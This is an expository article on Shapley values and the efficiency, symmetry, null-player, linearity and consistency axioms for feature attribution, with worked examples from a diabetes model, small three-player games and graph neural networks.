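# Efficiency, symmetry and consistency axioms for feature attribution, and how they constrain explanations of structured inputs

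## Dividing a prediction among its inputs: games, coalitions and the Shapley value

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number, which represents that part's share of the credit or blame for the prediction. The parts may be columns of a table, words in a sentence or atoms in a molecule. Attribution is narrower than explanation in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) separates it from causal analysis, which concerns how the output would change if someone intervened on a feature in the world.

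One of the leading approaches uses the Shapley value, a rule for sharing a joint gain that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Its appeal comes from a theorem showing that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms, including efficiency (the shares add up to the whole) and symmetry (interchangeable parts receive equal shares). The theorem treats the inputs as an unstructured list, but many real inputs have structure. Atoms have bonds, one column of a table may be a cause of another, and pixels form regions, so it matters how far the axioms carry over to such inputs.

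### From a prediction to a game

The difficulty appears in a small linear model that Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model predicts a score for how far the disease has progressed after a year. It uses three of the ten available features: body mass index (coefficient 399), average blood pressure (4.9) and one blood serum measurement (291). The intercept is 154.15, close to the average score in the data. The standard version of this data set centres every feature on zero and scales it so that 0.1 is about two standard deviations above average.

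Suppose an invented patient has a value of 0.1 on all three features. The model's output is 154.15 + 39.9 + 0.49 + 29.1 = 223.64, which is 69.49 above its output for a patient who is average on all three. The 69.49 is easy to divide because each of the last three terms belongs to one feature.

Now suppose that the model also adds 20 points when body mass index and blood pressure are both this high. The excess becomes 89.49, and the extra 20 cannot be credited to either feature alone. If we start from the average patient and raise body mass index first, the output rises by 39.9, and raising blood pressure then adds 20.49. In the opposite order, blood pressure adds 0.49 and body mass index adds 59.9. There is no basis in the model for preferring either order, and interactions like this are what make attribution hard.

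Cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve together, has a vocabulary for this problem. Each feature is a player, and a coalition is a set of players that count as present while the others count as absent. A value function $v$, also called the game, assigns a number to every coalition. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Shapley values*, compare the model to a company in which the features are employees and the prediction is the profit that a given group of them brings in.

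To turn a model $f$ into a game one has to decide what the model receives in place of an absent feature. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline input $x'$, such as the average patient. Write $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ for the set of all players and $x$ for the input that needs explaining. Then

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S}) - f(x').$$

The features in $S$ keep their actual values and the rest take their baseline values. Subtracting $f(x')$ makes the empty coalition worth 0, so the full coalition is worth $f(x) - f(x')$, which is the amount to divide. Sundararajan and Najmi call the Shapley values of this game Baseline Shapley. Other ways of modelling absent features, such as averaging over the training data, produce different games and often different attributions.

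In the altered diabetes model, body mass index alone is worth 39.9, blood pressure alone 0.49, and the two together 60.39. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in $v$ when the player joins it. Blood pressure contributes 0.49 to the empty coalition and 20.49 to the coalition containing only body mass index. The attribution problem is to reduce all these marginal contributions to one number per player.

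### The Shapley value

Shapley's answer treats all orders alike. Let the players arrive one at a time, credit each with its marginal contribution to those already there, and average over all $n!$ orders of arrival. If $P_i^\pi$ is the set of players that precede player $i$ in the order $\pi$, the Shapley value of $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left( v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi) \right).$$

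For the diabetes patient, body mass index arrives before blood pressure in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so it receives (39.9 + 59.9)/2 = 49.9. Blood pressure receives (0.49 + 20.49)/2 = 10.49, and the serum measurement, which adds 29.1 whenever it arrives, receives 29.1. The three numbers sum to $v(N)$ = 89.49 because the contributions within each order telescope from 0 up to $v(N)$, and averaging over the orders preserves that total.

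Many orders place the same set of players ahead of $i$, and grouping them gives a second form of the formula. Fix a coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$. Its members can arrive in $|S|!$ different orders, and the players who come after $i$ can arrive in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ orders. Hence

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \gamma_{|S|} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right], \qquad \text{where } \gamma_s = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

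The factorial weights are the probabilities in a simple lottery, which Dehez (2015) describes in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*. The lottery first draws a size for the coalition that player $i$ will join, with every size from 0 to $n-1$ equally likely. It then draws a coalition of that size from the other players, with each such coalition equally likely. The player's expected marginal contribution is its Shapley value. With three players, the empty coalition and the pair of both other players carry weight 1/3 each, and the two single players carry 1/6 each. With ten players, the empty coalition has weight 1/10, while each of the 126 coalitions of size four has weight 1/1260. A player's contribution to the empty coalition, or to the coalition of all other players, therefore counts for far more than its contribution to any one middle-sized coalition.

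In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The lottery specifies what "at random" means. If every coalition were equally likely, whatever its size, the resulting numbers would be different and would not in general add up to $v(N)$.

Both forms take a lot of computation because a game with $n$ players has $2^n$ coalitions. With twenty features, that means about a million runs of the model. Practical tools mostly estimate the value, for example by sampling some of the orders.

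### From game theory to machine learning

The Shapley value originated in game theory, not in work on prediction. Roth recounts in *Introduction to the Shapley Value* that Shapley's 1953 paper proposed that one might put a number on the worth of playing a game. Hart (2008) calls the value a central solution concept of cooperative game theory in *Shapley Value*, with applications to economic and political models.

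Statisticians used the Shapley value before machine-learning researchers did. In 2001 Lipovetsky and Conklin used it to measure the importance of the variables in a linear regression, refitting the regression on every subset of variables. In 2009 Štrumbelj and colleagues applied it to individual predictions, still by retraining. Later methods avoided retraining. Datta and colleagues, in their 2016 work on quantitative input influence, kept one trained model and estimated Shapley values by sampling.

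Covert and Lee credit SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, with popularising Shapley values in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, where they observed that six existing methods all approximate the model near the given input by a constant plus one term for every feature present. Three of the six already used Shapley's formula. Of the others, LIME fits a simple linear model to outputs near the input, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee argued that only Shapley values, among all attributions of this form, meet three conditions they considered desirable, and they supplied faster ways of estimating them. The theorem was a large part of SHAP's appeal, though the estimation methods probably mattered as much to people who had models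 to explain.

### Dividends

A third way to write the Shapley value is to break the game into pieces so simple that nobody would dispute how to share them. For small games, this is the quickest method.

The pieces are unanimity games. For a non-empty set of players $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ is worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of $T$, and 0 to every other coalition. Any game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way:

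$$v = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq N} m(T)\, u_T.$$

The weight $m(T)$ is the dividend of $T$, a concept that the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1959. To see why the weights exist and are unique, evaluate both sides at a coalition $S$. Only the sets inside $S$ contribute, so $v(S)$ is the sum of the dividends of all non-empty subsets of $S$. One can then work upwards. A single player's dividend is its value alone. The dividend of a pair is what remains of the pair's value after subtracting those two:

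$$m(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}).$$

For three players one subtracts the dividends of the three pairs and the three single players, and so on up to $N$. Solving the recursion gives a closed formula,

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) call the same quantities Möbius interactions and read $m(S)$ as the part of the output that comes from all the members of $S$ together and not from any smaller group of them. A dividend can be negative. If two features carry the same information, so that each alone is worth 5 and the two together are also worth 5, the dividend of the pair is −5.

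The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of its coalition. The proof takes two steps. In the game $u_T$, the value jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment when the last member of $T$ arrives, so that member collects 1 and everyone else collects 0. Each of the $|T|$ members is last among them in the same number of orders, and so the Shapley value of each is $1/|T|$, with 0 for all players outside $T$. The second step uses the fact that the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values of $v$ with fixed weights. Its result for a weighted sum of games is therefore the same weighted sum of its results. Together the steps give

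$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

Dehez notes that Shapley's 1953 derivation of the weighted sum over coalitions used this expression as an intermediate step. In the diabetes example, the dividends for the single features are 39.9, 0.49 and 29.1. The pair of body mass index and blood pressure has a dividend of 20, which the two features split equally. The two redundant features each receive 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

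### Three small games

Three games with players 1, 2 and 3 are enough to tell many attribution rules apart. Each corresponds to a model with three inputs, where the input to explain is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The product game is worth 6 if all three players are present and 0 otherwise. The ends game is worth 6 if players 1 and 3 are present, with or without player 2, and 0 otherwise. The pairs game is worth 2 for each pair of players present, so the full coalition is worth 6.

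| Game | Model | Value of {1,2} | Value of {1,3} | Value of {2,3} | Value of {1,2,3} | Non-zero dividends | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $6x_1x_2x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 for {1,2,3} | (2, 2, 2) |
| Ends | $6x_1x_3$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 for {1,3} | (3, 0, 3) |
| Pairs | $2(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 for each pair | (2, 2, 2) |

The product game is 6 times a unanimity game, so its only dividend, 6, is split equally among the three players, who get 2 each. A plain average over the four coalitions that a player could join would give each player 6/4 = 1.5, or 4.5 in all, and leave 1.5 of the prediction unassigned. In the ends game, the only dividend belongs to players 1 and 3, who get 3 each. Player 2 doesn't change the value of any coalition, so it gets 0. In the pairs game, each pair has a dividend of 2, which leaves 6 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 0 for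 the trio. Each player belongs to two pairs and gets half of each dividend, 1 + 1 = 2. Averaging over the orders of arrival gives the same result, because the first player to arrive adds 0, the second 2 and the third 4, and each player is equally often in each place.

The product and pairs games receive the same attributions, although the models behave differently. Removing one player reduces the value from 6 to 0 in the product game, but only to 2 in the pairs game. A three-player game has seven free numbers, one for each nonempty coalition. The Shapley value reduces these to three, so different games can receive the same attributions.

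### Graphs as inputs

The players in these games are only labels, but when the input is a graph, they also have neighbours. A graph consists of nodes, edges that join some pairs of nodes, and a list of features for each node. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Later comparisons that need a graph for the three games use the path 1–2–3, in which edges join node 2 to nodes 1 and 3.

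A graph neural network (GNN) starts from the node features and updates them layer by layer through message passing. In each layer, every node merges its neighbours' current representations in a way that does not depend on their order, then combines the result with its own representation. After $\ell$ layers, a node's representation can depend only on nodes at most $\ell$ edges away, which form its receptive field. To make one prediction for the whole graph, a readout pools all the final representations, for example by adding them up, and an output layer turns the result into a score.

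The computation is short enough to write out if we omit the learned weights. Let the nodes of the path carry the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let each layer replace a node's number with the sum of itself and its neighbours. After one layer, the nodes hold $a+b$, $a+b+c$ and $b+c$, so node 1 does not yet depend on $c$. After two layers, node 1 holds $2a+2b+c$, and a readout that sums all three nodes returns $5a+7b+5c$. Against a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are $5a$, $7b$ and $5c$. The middle node's number has a larger coefficient because it reaches the output by more routes.

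To explain a trained GNN, Muschalik and colleagues treat the nodes as players. They compute a coalition's value by running the network with the features of all absent nodes set to a baseline, and they propose using each feature's average over the graph. The edges stay, so an absent node still relays messages. A GNN can therefore produce the ends game on the path. Node 2 combines the signals from its two neighbours, and the readout returns 6 when both neighbours are present, regardless of node 2's own features. Node 2's Shapley value is 0, even though the two signals meet only there.

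## Efficiency and symmetry, and the proof that they lead to the Shapley value

Node 2's attribution of 0 follows from the null player axiom, which assigns 0 to any player that never changes a coalition's value by joining it. The Shapley value is the only attribution rule that satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, symmetry and linearity. An attribution rule $\phi$ takes any game $v$ on the players $N$ and returns one number $\phi_i(v)$ for each player. The axioms are conditions on the rule, so they must hold for every game, not only for the model being explained.

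### The four axioms

Efficiency requires that, for every game,

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N).$$

For an explanation, efficiency means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. A doctor who learns that a patient's score is 69.49 points above average can check that the listed contributions add up to 69.49. The axiom is less useful to an engineer who wants to know how far the output would fall if one sensor failed. In the product game, removing any one of the three inputs lowers the output by 6. These drops total 18, but efficiency requires the attributions to total 6.

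Symmetry concerns pairs of players. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v).$$

Inputs that play the same part in the prediction thus receive the same number. Two joint loan applicants whose equal incomes the model treats alike would reasonably expect this, but someone who wants to shorten the list of inputs might not. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, point out that two strongly correlated features get about the same attribution under symmetry, although one of them is redundant. For the two redundant features, each worth 5 alone and 5 together, symmetry rules out the split (5, 0), which would show the user that one can be dropped. A user who knows that one feature causes the other may also prefer to give them different attributions.

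Symmetry is slightly weaker than anonymity, the requirement that relabelling the players relabels the attributions and changes nothing else. If $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable, swapping their labels leaves the game unchanged, so an anonymous rule must give them equal attributions. But a rule could satisfy symmetry without being anonymous, for example by giving player 1 a bonus only in games where no other player is interchangeable with it.

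Under the null player axiom, $\phi_i(v) = 0$ whenever $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$. An auditor checking that a model does not use an applicant's sex would want this guarantee, since a nonzero attribution to an unused feature would be a false alarm. A chemist tracing how a signal crosses a molecule might not want it, because node 2 gets zero in the ends game on the path even though the two signals meet there.

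Linearity relates the attributions in different games. For any games $v$ and $w$ and any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$\phi_i(av + bw) = a\,\phi_i(v) + b\,\phi_i(w).$$

Additivity is the case $a = b = 1$. With a fixed baseline, the game for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their games, so linearity lets us explain the parts of a model separately and combine the results. This suits a random forest, whose prediction is the average of many decision trees' predictions. It is less useful when a lender rejects an applicant because the average of two risk scores exceeds a cut-off. Linearity relates the explanation of the average to the explanations of the two scores, but it does not extend to the rejection, which is not a weighted sum of the scores.

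Shapley's 1953 list was shorter, with only anonymity, additivity and a condition that combines efficiency with the null player axiom. Under that condition, if no player outside a set $T$ ever affects the value, the shares of the members of $T$ add up to $v(T)$.

### The proof

The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Efficiency and linearity are already clear from the formulas. A null player's contributions are all 0, so their average is 0. To prove symmetry, we pair each order of arrival with the order in which $i$ and $j$ have swapped places. If the two players are interchangeable, $i$ adds as much in the original order as $j$ adds in the swapped one, so their averages are equal.

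We must still show that no other rule satisfies the four axioms. Let $\phi$ be any rule that satisfies them, and consider the game $c\,u_T$, a unanimity game multiplied by a number $c$.

1. A player outside $T$ changes the value of no coalition, so the null player axiom gives it 0.
2. Take two members $i$ and $j$ of $T$, and a coalition $S$ that contains neither. Adding $i$ leaves $j$ missing and adding $j$ leaves $i$ missing, so both enlarged coalitions are worth 0. The two players are interchangeable, and symmetry gives them equal attributions.
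3. The full coalition is worth $c$. By efficiency the $|T|$ equal attributions sum to $c$, so each of them is $c/|T|$.

Now write any game $v$ as the sum of its pieces $m(T)\,u_T$, where $m(T)$ is the dividend of $T$. By linearity, player $i$'s attribution is the sum of $m(T)/|T|$ over all the sets $T$ that contain it. This is the dividend formula for the Shapley value, so $\phi$ is the Shapley value. ∎

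In the pairs game, the three steps show that the attributions for the three pieces must be (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so by linearity the attribution for the whole game is their sum, (2, 2, 2). Additivity is enough for the whole argument, because the steps already cover every multiple $c$.

The proof depends heavily on linearity. Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom determine the attributions in unanimity games, but in a typical game no player is null and no two players are interchangeable, so only efficiency constrains the attributions. The diabetes model with the extra 20 points is such a game, and without linearity the other three axioms require only that its attributions sum to 89.49. A rule that gave all 89.49 to blood pressure in this one game would satisfy all three.

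### What becomes possible without each axiom

A few simple rules show that none of the four axioms follows from the other three. The last column of the table uses the original linear diabetes model, with the features in the order body mass index, blood pressure and serum measurement.

| Rule | Axiom it fails | Product game | Ends game | Pairs game | Linear diabetes model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
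| Shapley value | none | (2, 2, 2) | (3, 0, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | (39.9, 0.49, 29.1) |
| Banzhaf value | efficiency | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (3, 0, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | (39.9, 0.49, 29.1) |
| Leave-one-out | efficiency | (6, 6, 6) | (6, 0, 6) | (4, 4, 4) | (39.9, 0.49, 29.1) |
| Fixed order 1, 2, 3 | symmetry | (0, 0, 6) | (0, 0, 6) | (0, 2, 4) | (39.9, 0.49, 29.1) |
| Equal split among all | null player | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (23.16, 23.16, 23.16) |
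| Equal split among non-null players | linearity | (2, 2, 2) | (3, 0, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | (23.16, 23.16, 23.16) |

The Banzhaf value takes its name from John Banzhaf, who wrote about weighted voting in 1965. It is the plain average of a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players:

$$\beta_i(v) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{2^{n-1}}.$$

Dividends show why the Banzhaf values can add up to the wrong total. In the game $u_T$, a member of $T$ makes a difference only to coalitions that already contain the other $|T| - 1$ members, which are a fraction $1/2^{|T|-1}$ of all coalitions. Together, the members of $T$ therefore receive $|T|/2^{|T|-1}$ of the dividend, which is all of it when $T$ has one or two members, three quarters when it has three, and about 2 per cent when it has ten. The Banzhaf values therefore add up to the correct total in the ends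 and pairs games, but to only 4.5 instead of 6 in the product game.

People still use it, partly because it is easier to compute. According to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), it has computational advantages for models made of decision trees and often ranks features much as the Shapley value does. A user who only wants the ranking may not need the values to add up to the total.

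Leave-one-out gives each player $i$ the value $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, the loss from removing that player alone, which is what the engineer with the sensors wanted to know. The method satisfies symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom.

Without symmetry, one can let the players arrive in a single fixed order and credit each with what it adds. In the product game, the last player then receives the entire 6 only because it arrives last. Without the null player axiom, one can split the total equally among all players, which gives player 2 a third of the credit in the ends game.

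The last rule in the table divides $v(N)$ equally among the players that are not null. It agrees with the Shapley value on all three small games, so we cannot use them to see what linearity contributes. We can see it in the diabetes model, where the rule gives body mass index and blood pressure 23.16 each, although body mass index raised the score by 39.9 and blood pressure raised it by 0.49.

### Semivalues, the Weber set and the Harsanyi set

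Most of these rules belong to larger families. A semivalue keeps symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom but drops efficiency. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, studied this family. In a semivalue, a player's contributions carry weights that depend only on the size of the coalition it joins:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k \cdot \binom{n-1}{k}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \\ |S| = k}} \left( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right).$$

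The weights $w_0, \dots, w_{n-1}$ are non-negative and sum to 1. With three players they are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the Shapley value, (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) for the Banzhaf value and (0, 0, 1) for leave-one-out. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) notes that the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. This follows from the uniqueness proof, since an efficient semivalue satisfies all four axioms. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider class of probabilistic values, in which each player may have its own weights for different coalitions, so symmetry can fail as well as efficiency.

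The Shapley value is an average of weighted Banzhaf values, which are a family of semivalues. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) uses a weighted Banzhaf value, in which every other feature is present independently with probability $p$. In the product game, a player gets $6p^2$, because it adds 6 only if both other players are present. Setting $p = 1/2$ gives the Banzhaf value of 1.5. Averaging over all $p$ between 0 and 1 gives $\int_0^1 6p^2\,dp = 2$, the Shapley value. The same is true in every $n$-player game, since the integral of $p^{s}(1-p)^{n-1-s}$ over the same range is the Shapley weight of a coalition of size $s$.

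Other families of rules keep efficiency and give up symmetry. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, recommend two of them for explaining models. One is the Weber set, which contains every rule that assigns each player its expected marginal contribution under some probability distribution over orders of arrival. All these rules are efficient because the contributions telescope in every order. A uniform distribution gives the Shapley value, and a distribution concentrated on one order gives the fixed-order rule.

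The Harsanyi set consists of the rules that divide each dividend $m(T)$ among the members of $T$ in fixed non-negative proportions, which may differ from one set to the next. It corresponds to the uniqueness proof without step 2, where players outside $T$ still get nothing and the members still share $c$, but their shares need not be equal. Every rule in the Weber set is also in the Harsanyi set, with player $i$'s proportion of $m(T)$ equal to the probability that $i$ arrives last among the members of $T$. The reverse isn't true. For example, a rule in the Harsanyi set can give the whole dividend of {1, 2} to player 1, that of {2, 3} to player 2 and that of {1, 3} to player 3. No distribution over orders can do this, because player 1 would always have to arrive after 2, 2 after 3, and 3 after 1.

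### Choosing a rule by its purpose

With so many rules available, researchers have recently moved away from asking which one is correct. Sarpong and Commey treat choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep. Il Idrissi and colleagues go further and argue that the axioms do little to justify using the Shapley value to explain models. They observe that axioms govern only how a rule summarises the coalition values, so no rule can correct a badly chosen value function. They hold that efficiency is the one property an explanation needs, because it ties the attributions to the quantity under study, and that the rest of the rule should suit the purpose.

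Their main example concerns spurious features. Suppose a model adds two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and never uses a third, $X_3$, which has correlation $\rho$ with $X_1$. All three have variance 1, and $X_2$ is independent of the others. The task is to divide the variance of the model's output in a game that counts the information each feature gives about that output. $X_3$ is not a null player in this game, because its correlation with $X_1$ makes it informative about the output. The Shapley value gives $X_3$ a share of $\rho^2/4$, which at $\rho = 0.9$ is about 20 per cent, and leaves $X_1$ with 30 per cent. A rule called proportional marginal effects gives 50 per cent each to $X_1$ and $X_2$ and nothing to $X_3$. It gives up linearity to do this, because its proportions depend on the game.

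The example is a good argument for choosing rules by purpose, but a weaker one for relying on efficiency alone. An equal split among all players is also efficient, and it shows only the model's total. Some further condition has to connect each attribution to what that feature does.

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, reach a similar view by checking which rules satisfy which conditions. One condition they add to the classical list is that an attribution should be positive if removing the feature from the full input lowers the value, negative if it raises the value, and zero if it changes nothing. Leave-one-out satisfies this by definition, but the Shapley value can fail it. In one game they construct, the coalitions {1} and {2, 3} are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. Every player's Shapley value is 0, yet removing player 1 from the full coalition raises the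 value from 0 to 1. The Shapley value can fail the condition even when adding a player never lowers the value. For example, two redundant features worth 5 alone and 5 together get 2.5 each, although removing either one changes nothing. Naudot and colleagues prove that the Shapley and Banzhaf values both have the right sign when every addition strictly raises the value. They suggest leave-one-out for decisions about individual features, and the Shapley or Banzhaf value for describing how features contribute across subsets.

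People often explain events in a way that resembles leave-one-out. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton about beetles whose wings grow longer at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people are said to prefer the temperature as an explanation, because the temperature was necessary and neither mutation was. If long wings count as 1, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, while leave-one-out gives 1, 0 and 0. Both methods rank the temperature first, so they differ less than the objection suggests, but the Shapley value still gives a third of the credit to mutations that people would leave out.

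### Does linearity mean anything for an explanation?

Kumar and colleagues also criticize linearity. They argue that adding two games is not especially meaningful, and they cite a textbook in which the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms in their version of the theorem. They accept that the axiom is useful for linear models, where dropping it would allow an equal split among non-null players, but they object that Shapley values are just as uninformative when the model is not additive.

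Their counterexample is a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and have mean 0. The model's expected output given any incomplete coalition is 0, so each feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. With the inputs 100, 0.1 and 0.6, the product is 6 and each feature gets 2.

The calculation is right, but it isn't an argument against linearity. The game is 6 times the unanimity game on all the players, so efficiency and symmetry alone give (2, 2, 2). Anyone who wants unequal shares has to give up one of those two axioms or choose a different game. It is also unclear that the shares should be unequal, since resetting any one feature to its average reduces the value from 6 to 0.

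Kumar and colleagues judge attributions by whether they reveal which change to the data would move the prediction most, and they have a point, because people do use attributions this way. In the example, raising the first feature by one unit adds 0.06 to the output, while raising the second by one unit adds 60, yet both features receive equal shares. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a single-feature model, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. A person with $x = 1$ scores 2 against an average of 0, so the attribution is 2. The person might conclude that a higher $x$ would help, but the score is already at its maximum. When there is only one feature, efficiency alone determines the attribution, so choosing a different efficient rule would not prevent the mistake.

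There are two good answers to the charge that sums of games are meaningless. One is that in machine learning they often do have a meaning, as with the trees of a random forest. The other is that the Shapley value does not depend on linearity for its uniqueness. Strong monotonicity can take its place, and so can a condition called balanced contributions, which Fryer and colleagues describe as a replacement for symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom together. Write $v^{-j}$ for the game that remains when player $j$ leaves altogether. Balanced contributions requires

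$$\phi_i(v) - \phi_i(v^{-j}) = \phi_j(v) - \phi_j(v^{-i}).$$

For any two players, removing either one changes the other's attribution by the same amount. In the altered diabetes model, removing blood pressure from the game lowers the Shapley value of body mass index by 10, from 49.9 to 39.9. Removing body mass index also lowers the value of blood pressure by 10, from 10.49 to 0.49.

This condition and efficiency together allow only one rule, which can be proved by a short induction on the number of players. In a one-player game, efficiency gives the player the whole value. If the attributions are fixed for every game with fewer than $n$ players, the condition fixes the difference $\phi_i(v) - \phi_j(v)$ for every pair of players in an $n$-player game. Efficiency fixes the sum, and the differences and the sum determine all $n$ attributions. The proof does not involve adding games, so a sceptic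 about linearity may find this condition easier to accept, although it requires the rule to cover games with fewer players as well.

### Do the axioms help with choosing features?

Feature selection means finding a small set of features from which a model can predict well. A common method is to compute Shapley values for all the features and keep the highest-ranked ones. Fryer and colleagues argue that the axioms don't guarantee that this works, and may even be reasons not to use it.

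One of their examples is a taxi ride on which the homes of players 1 and 2 lie on the way to player 3's. A coalition's value is the fare to its most distant member's home, which is 3 for player 1, 7 for player 2 and 10 for player 3. The Shapley values are (1, 3, 6). Feature selection would need only player 3, who achieves the full value of 10 alone. Players 1 and 2 still receive credit because they add value to coalitions without player 3. The ranking is fine here, and the selection error arises only if someone keeps every feature with a positive attribution.

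Their "secret holder" game produces a wrong ranking. Player 1 is worth 0 alone, players 2 and 3 are worth 7 each and also 7 together, and player 1 with one or both of the others is worth 10. The Shapley values are (2, 4, 4). Keeping the two players with the highest values gives {2, 3}, which is worth 7, while {1, 2} and {1, 3} are each worth 10. The Banzhaf value, which drops efficiency, leads to the same pair, with values of (2.25, 4.25, 4.25).

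Efficiency causes a separate problem when extra features can lower the score, as they can under measures that penalise a model for its size, such as the Akaike information criterion. The attributions must add up to the worth of the full set of features, which may be less than the worth of the subset one is looking for.

The usual defence of the Shapley value is that the problem comes from the choice of game. Naudot and colleagues endorse this defence for a different set of counterexamples, and experiments by Fryer and colleagues partly support it. In one experiment, the target is the sum of three independent features plus noise, and a fourth feature, $Z$, is the same sum with separate noise. $Z$ adds no information about the target once the three features are known. Yet when the game measures the share of variance that a linear regression explains, $Z$ gets the highest Shapley value, 0.26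 against 0.16 for each of the others. Ranking features by the average size of their SHAP values in a trained model also puts $Z$ first. SAGE, which computes Shapley values for the model's prediction error, puts it last, with 1 against 4 for each of the others. Across three such experiments, SHAP performed poorly every time and SAGE did well in two. SAGE failed on a version of the secret holder game, so a better game helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

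No rule that satisfies symmetry could solve it entirely. Suppose that features $a$ and $b$ are duplicates, worth 5 each and 5 together, and that $c$ adds 2 to any coalition. The best single feature is $a$ or $b$, worth 5, and the best pair is one of them with $c$, worth 7. Symmetry requires $a$ and $b$ to have equal scores. If $c$ ranks above them, the top single feature is $c$, worth only 2. If $c$ ranks below them, the top pair is the two duplicates, worth only 5. This happens under the Shapley value, which gives $c$ a score of 2 and the duplicates 2.5 each. If all three tie, the choice is arbitrary. A single score per feature is not enough because how much a feature adds depends on which others are already selected.

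## The different conditions called consistency

The SHAP literature uses "consistency" to mean strong monotonicity, which can replace linearity in the uniqueness theorem. Game theorists use the same word for two other conditions. In 1989 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell applied it to rules under which some players can take their shares and leave without changing what the others receive. In 2001 Gérard Hamiache introduced associated consistency, under which the attributions stay the same when every coalition claims part of the gains it could make with outsiders. Each of the three conditions leads to the Shapley value when combined with a few other axioms, but a rule can satisfy one and fail another.

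### Strong monotonicity

Strong monotonicity compares one player's position in two games, $v$ and $w$, with the same players. If

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\geq\; w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\},$$

then $\phi_i(v) \geq \phi_i(w)$. In SHAP's version the two games come from two models that receive the same input.

In the ends game, player 1 adds 6 to the coalitions {3} and {2,3}. In the product game, it adds 6 only to {2,3}. Its contributions are never smaller in the ends game, so the condition requires its attribution there to be at least as large. The Shapley values satisfy this, giving player 1 3 in the ends game and 2 in the product game. The condition doesn't determine whether player 1's attribution should be larger in the ends game or the pairs game, because player 1 adds more to {3} in the ends game (6 against 2) but more to {2} in the pairs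 game (2 against 0).

H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. It satisfies strong monotonicity because it averages marginal contributions with positive weights. The uniqueness proof relies on an observation of Young's that van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, also uses. If a player's marginal contributions are the same in two games, the strong monotonicity inequality holds in both directions, so the player's attribution must be the same in both.

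The diabetes model with the extra 20 points illustrates this. Blood pressure's contributions do not change if we delete the 39.9 points that belong to body mass index alone and the 29.1 that belong to the serum measurement. That leaves a game worth 20.49, with dividends of 0.49 for blood pressure and 20 for the pair. The serum measurement is a null player in this smaller game and gets 0. Body mass index contributes the same as it would if the dividend of 20 were the only one. Symmetry would give it 10 in that case, so it gets 10 here too. Efficiency then gives blood pressure 20.49 − 10 = 10.49, which is its Shapley value. We have compared games without assuming that attributions add up across them.

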